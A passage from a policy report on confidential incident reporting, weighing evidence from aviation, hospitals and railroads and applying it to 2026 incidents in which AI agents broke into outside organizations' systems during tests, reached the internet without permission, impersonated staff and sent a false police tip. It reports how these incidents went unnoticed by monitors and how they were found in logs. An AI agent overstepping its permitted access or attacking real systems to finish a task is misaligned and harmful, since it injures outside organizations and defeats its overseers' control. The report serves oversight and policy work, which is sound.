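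The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that Bonta's office had served the company with a subpoena on September 30.

These two parts of the case give companies conflicting incentives. Companies may conclude from the use of OpenAI's research that publishing less is safer, but from the gap between 80 and 27 that partial disclosure is risky. A company that discloses every incident gives plaintiffs more to quote but makes it harder for them to argue that it hid anything. A company that discloses nothing avoids both problems unless somebody investigates.

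California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, such as by misleading statement. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in.

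A privilege like the hospitals' would not have blocked much of this evidence, because OpenAI had published some of it and the state's investigators had obtained the rest. The privilege could have let OpenAI share the research privately with other developers. If OpenAI had done that instead of publishing, California would have had less to quote, but the public would also have known less.

Employees' warnings can also become evidence. A Florida lawsuit filed in June accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Accusations like this could lead managers to take written warnings more seriously, or to ask staff to stop putting warnings in writing.

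### What the White House has offered

The White House task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force, began by telling AI developers on October 9 to disclose incidents immediately, warning that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". It offered them no protection in return. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the task force did not specify the consequences for developers who delay.

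In November the task force turned to legal relief, mainly for organizations that come under attack. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that members discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Standards for AI developers to report their own safety incidents were a separate item. The task force later urged agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to a think tank newsletter summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

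Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that a presidential memo dated December 7 directs agencies to spend the next year encouraging voluntary reports and proposing ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they reported.

The memo calls for agencies to propose protections, so a company that reports an incident now can't count on them. Even a generous federal policy would leave state law in place. California could still sue, as could other states, several of which have joined a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI about the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

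### Do these shields deny victims evidence?

Someone harmed by an AI system may need the company's analysis more than a patient needs the hospital's. A patient's lawyer can give the medical chart to an independent doctor. The victim of a rogue agent may get millions of lines of logs from a system that few people outside the company understand, while the company withholds its ten-page explanation of what went wrong. Access to the facts helps the victim little if finding them in the logs costs more than the lawsuit is worth.

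Defenders of privilege answer that the explanation would never have existed without it, so the victim loses nothing. American courts accept similar reasoning about repairs. A plaintiff generally can't use the fact that a company fixed a hazard after an accident to prove that it was negligent, because otherwise companies might hesitate to make repairs. But an AI developer whose agent has broken into another company needs to know why, if only to stop it happening again, and would probably investigate even without privilege. The defenders' argument is stronger for near misses, which nobody outside the company knows about and the company could easily ignore.

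There is also little evidence that privilege alone encourages reporting. Hospitals have had this privilege for two decades, yet few patient safety organizations contributed to the national database in 2022. What victims lose through privilege is easier to identify than the safety benefit meant to justify it.

*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected making the government a liability shield for AI companies, telling them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility". The law can protect reports without removing companies' liability. The hospital privilege limits which documents can be used as evidence, but a negligent hospital is still liable for the harm it caused.

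A law could also give less protection than the hospital privilege, by providing only that sending an analysis to a receiving body does not waive any privilege it already has. The 2015 cybersecurity law does this for warnings about attacks. Victims could still demand the same documents from the company as they can now, and the company's lawyers would have one less reason to keep the lessons from other developers.

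## Does voluntary reporting improve safety?

Secrecy and immunity have costs, so reports need to make something safer to be worth having. The argument that they do depends on four claims:

1. Protecting people brings in more reports.
2. The reports reveal hazards.
3. Organizations change something to remove those hazards.
4. The changes reduce harm.

There is fairly good evidence that voluntary reporting systems collect honest reports, weaker evidence that organizations change their procedures in response, and weaker evidence still that those changes reduce harm. A hospital can collect thousands of honest reports and change nothing, or rewrite its procedures and injure just as many patients.

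### Protection brings in more reports

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal what was in its incident reports. A year later the regulator was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to a talk in *Learning from Incidents* by one of its directors (Christensen, 2007).

Parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), anyone who reports an event within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also makes it an offense to break a report's confidentiality.

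Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because controllers now also had to report events such as equipment failures and deviations from procedure. Reports of aircraft that came too close together roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilot reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

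As that title indicates, the law also made reporting compulsory, and people who fail to report can be fined. We therefore can't tell how many of Denmark's extra reports came from protection rather than the new duty. The drop in 1998 is better evidence that protection affects reporting, since it followed a breach of confidentiality and Christensen mentions no change in penalties.

Reporting has fallen when protection for reporters failed. It fell when the FAA withdrew immunity from its near-collision program, and it fell by 50% in the Netherlands after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a 1998 incident, in which a Delta crew abandoned a takeoff because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. The court found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them, according to the journalist Moxon. The prosecution alone therefore seems to have been enough to discourage people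 from reporting.

*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the first four pilot sites of an American railroad program that NASA now helps run. At two sites, the share of workers willing to file a report rose from about half to 83%. At Site 4 it fell from 82% to 62%. Of the unwilling workers there, 55% said that reporting was too much bother and only 29% said that they feared punishment, even though one worker at the site had lost six months' work over an offense related to a report.

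### Reports reveal some hazards that other methods miss

Hospital staff report only a small share of the harm that reviewers find in patients' records, but their reports can include information missing from those records. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies, eight of which compared reporting with other methods, and found no firm evidence that reporting worked better overall.

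Staff reports and record reviews often found different problems. In an Australian intensive care unit, staff reported near misses and equipment faults that were missing from the medical records, while the records showed infections and untreated pain. Dutch surgeons reported some serious events that record reviewers had missed, although the reviewers found more events in total.

Rail workers also revealed hazards that they had previously hidden. A train that passes through a switch set the wrong way can damage the switch, which can then derail the next train. At one pilot site, interviewees said that crews used to try to repair the switch themselves to avoid punishment, and sometimes got it wrong. At another, managers recorded more than eight times as many of these events after the program had been running for almost two years.

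The number of reports alone doesn't show whether a program is succeeding, because more reports don't always reveal more hazards. Site 4 received over three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, but many lacked the detail needed to find a cause. Ranney and colleagues concluded that some workers there cared more about protection from discipline than about preventing a repeat.

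### Known hazards sometimes lead to changes

The other 35 studies in the hospital review looked at what reporting systems achieved, and 33 of them described corrections such as new drug labels or transfusion guidelines. That share probably overstates how often reporting leads to corrections, because a hospital that collected reports and changed nothing would have had little reason to publish a study. Stavropoulou and colleagues also selected studies that contained data on the effects of reporting, and did not exclude weak ones.

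The kind of change also matters. All four studies of new technology, such as bar codes for blood transfusions, reported success. Twelve studies described new training, but only one gave direct evidence that the training worked. At a Canadian hospital, teaching staff how to avoid giving patients the wrong type of blood did not change the error rate.

Stavropoulou and colleagues found ten studies suggesting that reporting had changed an organization's culture or priorities, but none with enough evidence to show it. They found stronger effects where people agreed on what to report and somebody had the power to act on the reports. The FDA, for example, removed 75 drug products from the market over safety concerns between 1969 and 2002.

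The railroads also made practical changes, including a camera in a rail yard and reflective markers that made switch positions easier to see. But they did little to check whether the changes worked. Senior managers wanted the review teams to show that each proposal was worth its cost, but the teams lacked the training and data to do so. Some workers outside the program couldn't name anything it had changed.

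### Evidence that the changes reduce harm

The rail evaluation comes closest to testing the whole chain. The evaluators collected about five years of data from each of the four sites, two freight railroads and two passenger railroads.

| Site | Outcome | Before and after | What the evaluators compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-factors derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 to 2.87 (down 41%) | Another site at the same railroad, which went from 2.15 to 2.35 |
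| 2 | Derailments caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 to 0.56 (down 30%) | Months when nobody reported a damaged switch, including almost four years before the program |
| 3 | All yard derailments, per month | 3.2 to 2.6 (down 20%, not statistically significant) | The years before the program |
| 4 | Human-factors derailments per year | 3.8 to 2.2 (down 41%, not statistically significant) | Areas outside the program, where they fell 39% |

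Sites 1 and 4 had the same percentage fall, but only Site 1 did better than its comparison. Without a comparison, Site 4 would have looked like a success too, so it is hard to know what to conclude from Site 3, which had no comparison.

Site 1 provides the best evidence that reporting reduced accidents, but it started with more than twice the derailment rate of its comparison site. It may have had more easy problems to fix, or it may have joined after unusually bad years.

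At Site 2, derailments returned to about their old rate whenever workers stopped reporting damaged switches. A general improvement in rail safety would not explain that pattern. Reporting also has an obvious way to prevent derailments, since a qualified mechanic can repair a damaged switch before the next train arrives. Injuries fell 18% while the program was active, but the evaluators defined "active" differently for injuries than for derailments. Being able to choose among definitions made them more likely to find a pattern by chance.

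Site 3 also held 39% fewer disciplinary hearings, which the evaluation counts as a benefit. The drop probably did benefit the workers, but a program that waives discipline would reduce hearings even if nobody worked more safely. The evaluators had rejected a similar measure at Site 1 for this reason.

The pilots suggest that a well-run program can reduce a specific kind of accident, but only one site clearly did better than a separate comparison group. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examines how a large freight railroad set up its program but not whether accidents fell, so it doesn't settle the question.

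There is less evidence that voluntary reporting improves safety in hospitals. Few of the studies that Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed measured harm to patients. One group of 36 American hospitals and affiliates reported a 26% fall in death rates, adjusted for how sick patients were, but it was also running several other improvement projects and could not tell which had helped.

A Danish case is promising but has a similar weakness. Reports showed that private pilots were entering runways without permission, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The campaign may have first made pilots more likely to report the problem and then made the problem less common. But these are counts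 of reports, and there is no independent measure of how often pilots entered runways by mistake.

### The 83% fall in airline fatality risk

Airlines are the best-known example of success in sharing safety data. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) states that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government and industry group, "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", so even the FAA does not attribute the whole fall to data sharing.

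The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) began in 1997, after US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months that killed 841 people. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in its work, explained in AeroSafety World (2007) how it measured progress. A team listed past accidents, weighted them by severity, and estimated how much each new safety measure would have reduced each accident's risk. For example, it would estimate how much a better terrain alarm would have reduced the risk of a crash like the one near Cali in 1995. Using this method, the team estimated that CAST's measures had cut the risk by 73% by late 2007.

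A team working for CAST used a model to estimate that 73%, which covers the benefit from all of CAST's measures and does not isolate the effect of voluntary reports. CAST's first group of analysts worked from ten official investigations of crashes in which crews had flown working aircraft into the ground. The remedies included changes to cockpit equipment, aircraft design and pilot training. By 2009, no aircraft with a working terrain awareness and warning system had ever crashed this way, according to AeroSafety World (2009).

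The timing also limits how much of the decline pooled data can explain, because ASIAS opened only in 2007, when the decline was nearly over. Individual airlines already had reporting programs before then, and these may have contributed.

The risk of passenger death also roughly halved worldwide, from one death per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 to one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007, according to MIT News. The risk fell more steeply in the United States, but it started from an unusually bad period, so some recovery was likely even without CAST.

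There is a stronger case that shared data contributed to some later improvements. Terrain alarms were already preventing crashes, but pilots' reports showed that they sometimes went off when there was no danger, which made crews less inclined to trust them. Analysts used ASIAS to find out why the false alarms occurred, CAST recommended two changes, and reports of such alarms fell.

### Why proof is difficult

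Serious accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a reporting program improves safety. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents from 2000 to 2022 in which a US airliner was destroyed or someone died, slightly fewer than three a year. If a new program prevented a fifth of such accidents, there would be about 28 in the decade before it and 23 in the decade after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

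Minor events are common enough to count, but a reporting program can change how many are recorded even if the number that occur stays the same. In Amy Edmondson's nursing study, for example, units that were more open about mistakes had more recorded errors. A fall in reports can also mislead, because it may mean that people have given up on the system.

Organizations also tend to introduce reporting programs alongside other reforms, which makes it harder to tell what reporting itself adds. Stavropoulou and colleagues noted that several studies found reporting most effective as part of a wider safety effort, so combining reforms is sensible for a hospital even though it makes the evidence harder to interpret. Safety can also improve without better reporting. FlightGlobal describes a study that found European air traffic safety improving in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing,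 although the study partly measured compliance with safety rules rather than accidents.

Finally, organizations usually choose whether to join a reporting program. A railroad whose managers and unions can agree on one may already be better at solving problems than a railroad where they can't.

### What a trial for AI would measure

A trial of an AI reporting system could avoid several of these problems. There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups, but many organizations use AI agents. If 60 of them volunteered, a lottery could pick 30 to start reporting now and 30 to start a year later. Since all 60 would have volunteered, differences in willingness to join would not explain a difference in safety between the groups.

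Outside auditors would examine samples of every organization's logs without knowing which group the organization was in. They would look for control incidents, such as an agent entering a system that its operator had put off limits. This would give the trial a count of incidents that didn't depend on anyone's willingness to report them.

| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Protection brings in more reports | The share of incidents found by auditors that staff had also reported |
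| Reports reveal hazards | The number of confirmed hazards that the organization's own monitoring had missed |
| Organizations make changes | The share of those hazards fixed within 90 days, confirmed by a new test |
| Changes reduce harm | Incidents found by auditors per 10,000 agent tasks, and the resulting losses |

Suppose auditors find 1,000 incidents in each group in the year before the trial, and staff in the first group reported 100 of theirs. A year later, with the same amount of agent use, the first group has 600 incidents and its staff have reported 450 of them. Reports have more than quadrupled, while incidents have fallen 40%. The group still waiting has gone from 1,000 incidents to 800, perhaps because the models improved. The best estimate of the program's effect is therefore the difference between 800 and 600, a 25% reduction, rather than 40%.

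The researchers should publish their definitions and main outcome before the trial starts, so that they can't later choose whichever version looks best. They would also have to decide who receives warnings. If the receiving body sends its warnings to everyone, the waiting group will benefit too, and the trial will underestimate the program's value. Sending them to only half the organizations would solve that problem, but withholding a warning would be hard to defend if the hazard could seriously hurt someone. The receiving body could delay warnings about minor hazards and send the urgent ones to everyone immediately.

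There would probably be no catastrophes during even a large trial, so it could not directly measure whether reporting prevents them. Because minor and major failures can have different causes, auditors should record the cause of each incident as well as the total number of incidents.

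## Where AI differs from aviation and medicine

Confidential reporting suits airline pilots partly because of conditions that an AI company may not share. The case for copying it rests on five premises:

1. People see the failures.
2. Fear of punishment keeps them silent.
3. Someone can credibly remove that fear.
4. Reports are alike enough to show recurring causes.
5. Lessons can spread safely to those who will act on them.

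In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered or interfered with outside organizations' systems, mostly during tests. For the companies that build the models, these incidents best support the fourth premise and cast more doubt on the first three.

### How long each incident stayed hidden

| Incident | When it happened | Developer noticed | Affected organization learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
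| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 19–20 | Detected it that week | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From April | July 24 | July 27, though Anthropic could not reach one of the three | July 30 |
| A fourth Anthropic break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10 | Late September |
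| False tip to Philadelphia police from an Anthropic model | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

Immunity could speed up reporting only after a company has noticed an incident. The Philadelphia tip came from a model that was inventing and performing practice tasks on random web pages. It told police that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the message went to spam and never reached detectives, and that the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know about the tip for 72 days, and the police heard about it nine days later. OpenAI likewise took about two months to notice the Medicare breach, then almost four weeks to tell anyone in Australia.

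Google's case is harder to date. Fischer and Presta report that its Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside lab's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

In the published accounts, only Hugging Face detected the intruder on its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an AI agent had carried out the attack but that the company didn't know which model the agent used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach that same day, according to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI didn't realize that its own agents were responsible until July 20, when it asked for help canceling some stolen credentials. For four days, each company had information the other lacked. A body that receives AI incident reports could combine such information, as NASA's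 analysts do for pilots and controllers, if it took reports from victims as well as developers.

### People missed what the logs recorded

A pilot who mishears a clearance is in the cockpit and may notice the mistake and report it. In Anthropic's four cases, each model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time, and the company learned of the break-ins by searching old records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. The review missed the January break-in, which staff found while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases as serious.

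That work looks more like an airline's flight data program than NASA's reporting system, and it suggests that a developer should fund monitoring before it invites reports. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but they were not running on those tests.

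Checking promptly can make a large difference. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 actions beyond the limits of its own tests in 10 of 122 runs, mostly from one agent between July 25 and 28, and reported them on August 4. However, everyone in the field had just learned to look for such actions.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping certain AI logs may run out before anyone recognizes a slow-moving attack. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August, by which time a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the records of it.

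The best counterargument is that people did see one of the most important warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. Agents' heavy use of the same internal software later caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5. But the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, and the tests resumed. The lesson from the May near miss had not reached them, even though they worked at the same company as the team that saw it.

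It is still unclear whether there were other witnesses. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office asks Anthropic for the second time whether anyone there or at Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, noticed unusual activity before July 23. The office also asks whose job it was to review the network logs.

### Fear was not the only reason for silence

OpenAI attributes its missed warning partly to weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of trouble. If that is right, the team that saw the agent in May needed to know whom to tell and who could stop the tests, and a promise not to punish them would have done little. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on whom to tell and who can stop tests.

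Nobody outside the company has confirmed this explanation. The independent inquiry by METR (2026) covered June 26 to July 13, dates that OpenAI set, and did not examine how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. Staff may have had other reasons for not pressing the matter, including fear.

Two small organizations have shown that some people will describe their failures without legal protection. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, where they attempted an attack and impersonated Epoch's staff. They returned to the real site twice after Trajectory redirected them to a copy, but nobody was harmed.

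Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts on November 13. Trajectory's described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, the kind of detail that would not be in a log. Epoch proposed that testers get informed consent beforehand, monitor actively during a test and report fully afterwards.

Neely thinks each side was candid because it knew the other would publish. That seems plausible, but it limits what the example proves, because when an agent misbehaves entirely inside one company, there is no other party to publish a report. An evaluation firm can also gain a reputation for honesty by publishing, and disclosing an attempted attack is less damaging than disclosing a successful one.

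Large AI developers have less to gain from leniency than pilots do. A pilot who reports to NASA avoids a suspension that the FAA could otherwise impose. Fischer and Presta note that US companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone, since the federal computer crime law requires proof of intent. A government that rarely penalizes AI developers can offer them little leniency in exchange for reports. It could first create a duty and then waive part of the penalty for developers who come forward, but the waiver would matter only if the government enforced the duty.

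Companies still fear lawsuits, such as California's against OpenAI, and they also fear their competitors. After its July review, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed several ways its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. One difference it listed was that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behavior matches what its makers intend. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgment and concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It attributes the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly, and there is no evidence that rivalry caused it. But a company writing for customers and investors has a reason to argue that its case is milder than a competitor's, which it wouldn't have in a confidential report to an analyst.

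### Nobody can speak for all the victims

The FAA can waive its own penalties because a pilot's near miss usually happens within a system that the FAA regulates. By contrast, AI agents in 2026 entered organizations that included a software company, an Australian agency and an American city's police force. No single body could promise a developer protection from all of them. Fischer and Presta recount that even OpenAI's report to the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face led the office to open an investigation.

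CHIRP has a similar problem in shipping, yet seafarers use it. An AI version could start with promises that the parties can keep. A developer can promise not to discipline its engineers for reporting, and the receiving body can promise not to reveal their names, though neither promise would protect the developer itself.

Outside victims also limit how much can stay confidential. The two organizations Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the break-ins, and one of Anthropic's models had copied login credentials during an attack. If Anthropic had told only a confidential receiving body, the victims might have gone on using compromised systems. Pilots rarely face this conflict, because when two aircraft pass too close, there is no outside victim who needs a warning to prevent further harm.

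Even notifying the victim can fail when no office is set up to receive reports. OpenAI delayed its Medicare notice because it wanted to finish investigating first, then sent it to a public inbox that Services Australia, the agency concerned, checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on reporting by *The Guardian*, says the agency read the notice on September 11, informed the national cyber agency on September 15, and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for the access and for the company's response. A short early warning to a staffed office, with the analysis sent later, would have been better for everyone.

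### What the incidents had in common

There are far more ways for an AI agent to fail than for a pilot to mishear a clearance. Agents assemble tools, data and other agents as they work. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during testing. The 23 experts they consulted did not settle how to tell whether an incident involving one agent is likely to happen with others.

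The 2026 reports are more alike than this suggests, since they describe agents with no legitimate way to succeed, no good way to stop and a route to the internet. Nearly 200 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Trajectory's task was impossible by design, and in two of Anthropic's July cases the model turned to a real company after it had trouble reaching the fictional target.

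Philadelphia's false tip doesn't fit that pattern because it involved no impossible task. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in or make purchases but hadn't mentioned submitting forms. The same report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), sorts that and other lesser events into four categories, a crude version of what NASA's analysts do. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically.

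Lessons about a particular model can go out of date quickly. When Anthropic recreated a situation like these, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Because AI tests can be repeated, Anthropic was also able to check one of its own conclusions. One of its research models had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and in July the company treated this as a hopeful sign. Anthropic later reran the model from several points in the original record, and the attack continued most of the time, so the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

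Reruns take time, though, and a model may behave differently in a reconstruction that it believes to be fake. Investigators' views can also change a great deal as they work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR's inquiry found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two. Because the first explanation may be wrong, a body that receives AI incident reports should keep a developer's contact details for longer than NASA keeps a pilot's.

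### A rival's admission worked as a warning

The strongest evidence that AI companies can learn from each other is Anthropic's response to OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic started its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three break-ins of its own by July 24. By contrast, in aviation, United's 1974 warning had not reached TWA after six weeks.

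AI has so few leading developers that a body receiving incident reports could call them all in an afternoon. Each developer can also change its testing practices without waiting for a manufacturer. But Anthropic began its search in response to a public announcement that named OpenAI and received wide coverage in Fortune (2026) and other outlets. An anonymous bulletin saying that "a developer" had found a problem might or might not have prompted the same search.

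Publicity also lets potential victims check whether they were affected. After reports of incidents elsewhere, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, looked for OpenAI's agents on its sites and found unauthorized edits, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). A confidential alert to AI developers would not have reached Wikimedia.

Some details should stay private because they would help attackers. Anthropic left the affected organizations out of its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues worried that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. But other developers mainly need to know that a contractor and its client each misunderstood whether a test was connected to the internet, which would be of almost no use to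 an attacker.

Getting people to act on an incident report is harder than sharing it. In August, OpenAI published its account of agents pursuing impossible tasks through outside systems, yet in October Trajectory's agents reached Epoch's live website. Trajectory had deliberately set an impossible task to test for misbehavior, but leaving a live website within the agents' reach was an oversight.

### Developers, deployers and people who run open models

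Most of these difficulties apply to frontier developers. Deployers, such as a hospital or bank that uses an AI agent, are in a position closer to an airline's. Many employees watch the system work, they may fear their manager's reaction if they let a bad answer through, and their peers at hundreds of other organizations may be using the same product.

| Premise | Frontier developers | Deployers | People running open models |
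|---|---|---|---|
| People see the failure | Often only in logs, or at a contractor | Staff and customers often do | The user or the victim, if anyone |
| Fear keeps them silent | Companies fear lawsuits and rivals; the role of staff fear is unclear | Staff may fear their employer | Someone hard to trace has little to fear, and little reason to report |
| Someone can remove the fear | No single body for the company | The employer, and sometimes a sector regulator | Rarely |
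| Reports show recurring causes | Yes, in testing practices | Probably, where many use one product | Harder, since users can alter the model |
| Lessons reach those who can act | Within days, if the developer discloses | Through the supplier or a sector body | Each user has to hear and act separately |

Suppose a hospital's AI agent books a patient for the wrong scan and a clerk catches it. The clerk can explain that the screen showed two patients with the same surname. If five hospitals report this to a confidential body, that body can tell the supplier. This is much like confidential reporting in aviation. But the supplier may have the only complete log, so analysts would also need to be able to request its records.

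Open models, which anyone can download and run, remove that second source. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that developers of open models often can't observe incidents at all, so reporting should extend to every organization that supplies or deploys the software. They add that about half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 could operate in unconstrained environments.

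If an agent built on an open model had sent the Philadelphia tip, the company that trained the model would have had no log to search in September, and the person running the agent might never have looked for one. Only the police, who had filed the tip as spam, would have had a record of the event.

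## Proposed and existing AI reporting systems

As of December 2026, no organization runs a confidential incident reporting system for AI like the one NASA runs for aviation. Volunteers run public databases of AI failures, and members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange some warnings among themselves. Companies and governments have proposed several confidential systems, but none has opened.

### Seven design choices

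Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine hazardous American industries and identified seven choices that the designers of an AI system would have to make:

1. whether the goal is learning or holding someone accountable
2. who sends reports and who receives them
3. whether the reports cover safety, people's rights or security
4. how far a danger must develop before anyone reports it
5. whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
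6. whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or anonymous
7. what follows a report, such as a warning to others, publication, an audit or a penalty

The fourth choice is which of four things a system accepts reports about: hazards, situations, near misses or harm events. An AI agent's tendency to attack other systems when its task is impossible would be a hazard. Running that agent with an open internet connection would create what Wei and Heim call a situation. If the agent then attacked a company's server and failed, that would be a near miss, and if it broke in, that would be a harm event. A system that accepts only harm events would receive no report until after the server's owner had been harmed.

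Public databases such as the AI Incident Database let anyone submit a case. Wei and Heim consider these databases a good first step but find that they often lack the information needed to learn from a failure. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not the companies whose systems failed. Someone who read about a failure in a newspaper usually can't explain what the engineers knew, and newspapers seldom report near misses.

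### Early proposals

In 2023 Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed filling this gap with a system modeled on aviation. Developers, designers and deployers would report near misses voluntarily, in confidence and without punishment, so that others could learn how someone had prevented a serious incident.

A year later, the Federation of American Scientists published a more detailed plan. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposed a national reporting hub at NIST, the US standards agency, which works with AI companies but does not regulate them. People could reveal their names to the hub's staff alone, and the law would protect employees from retaliation. Organizations that shared redacted versions of their reports would get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's, which would give them a reason to contribute that many members of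 cybersecurity sharing programs lack. The estimated cost was $10 million to $25 million a year, several times what NASA spends on aviation reports.

The plan did less to limit how a company's report could be used afterwards. The hub's staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues wanted the government to minimize retribution against organizations that reported voluntarily, but proposed no rule to guarantee it. A company's lawyers would probably want limits like those on the FAA's use of NASA reports before they let anyone send the hub a candid account.

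*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written by Robusto for the advocacy group ARI, restated the plan and supported two bills in Congress. One would have created a public database of AI incidents, and the other would have required a study of how to set one up. Wei and Heim reported that the United States had enacted no such system by July 2025. NIST has not built the hub either, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November summary of a meeting of more than 400 people, still lists sharing incident information as future work.

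### Four newer arrangements

Four concrete arrangements date from 2025 and 2026. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is an industry proposal for a confidential reporting body. Three US agencies have published voluntary practices for handling incidents, the Frontier Model Forum runs a channel for its members, and Singapore has proposed an international pilot.

| | SAFE | Federal practices | Frontier Model Forum | Singapore's pilot |
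|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, published for comment in August 2026 | Published in October 2026 | Operating under a March 2025 agreement | Proposed in October 2026, with no start date |
| Who reports | Member organizations | Mainly organizations that train or test powerful agents | Member AI developers | Governments, businesses and other users |
| Who receives reports | The exchange | Affected parties, the government and the public | Other members | Undecided |
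| What they report | Security incidents and some near misses | Incidents in which agents exceed their limits | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Serious failures and near misses |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes, for organizations that join | No | No | No |
| New legal protection | None | None | None | Undecided |

### What SAFE's members would report

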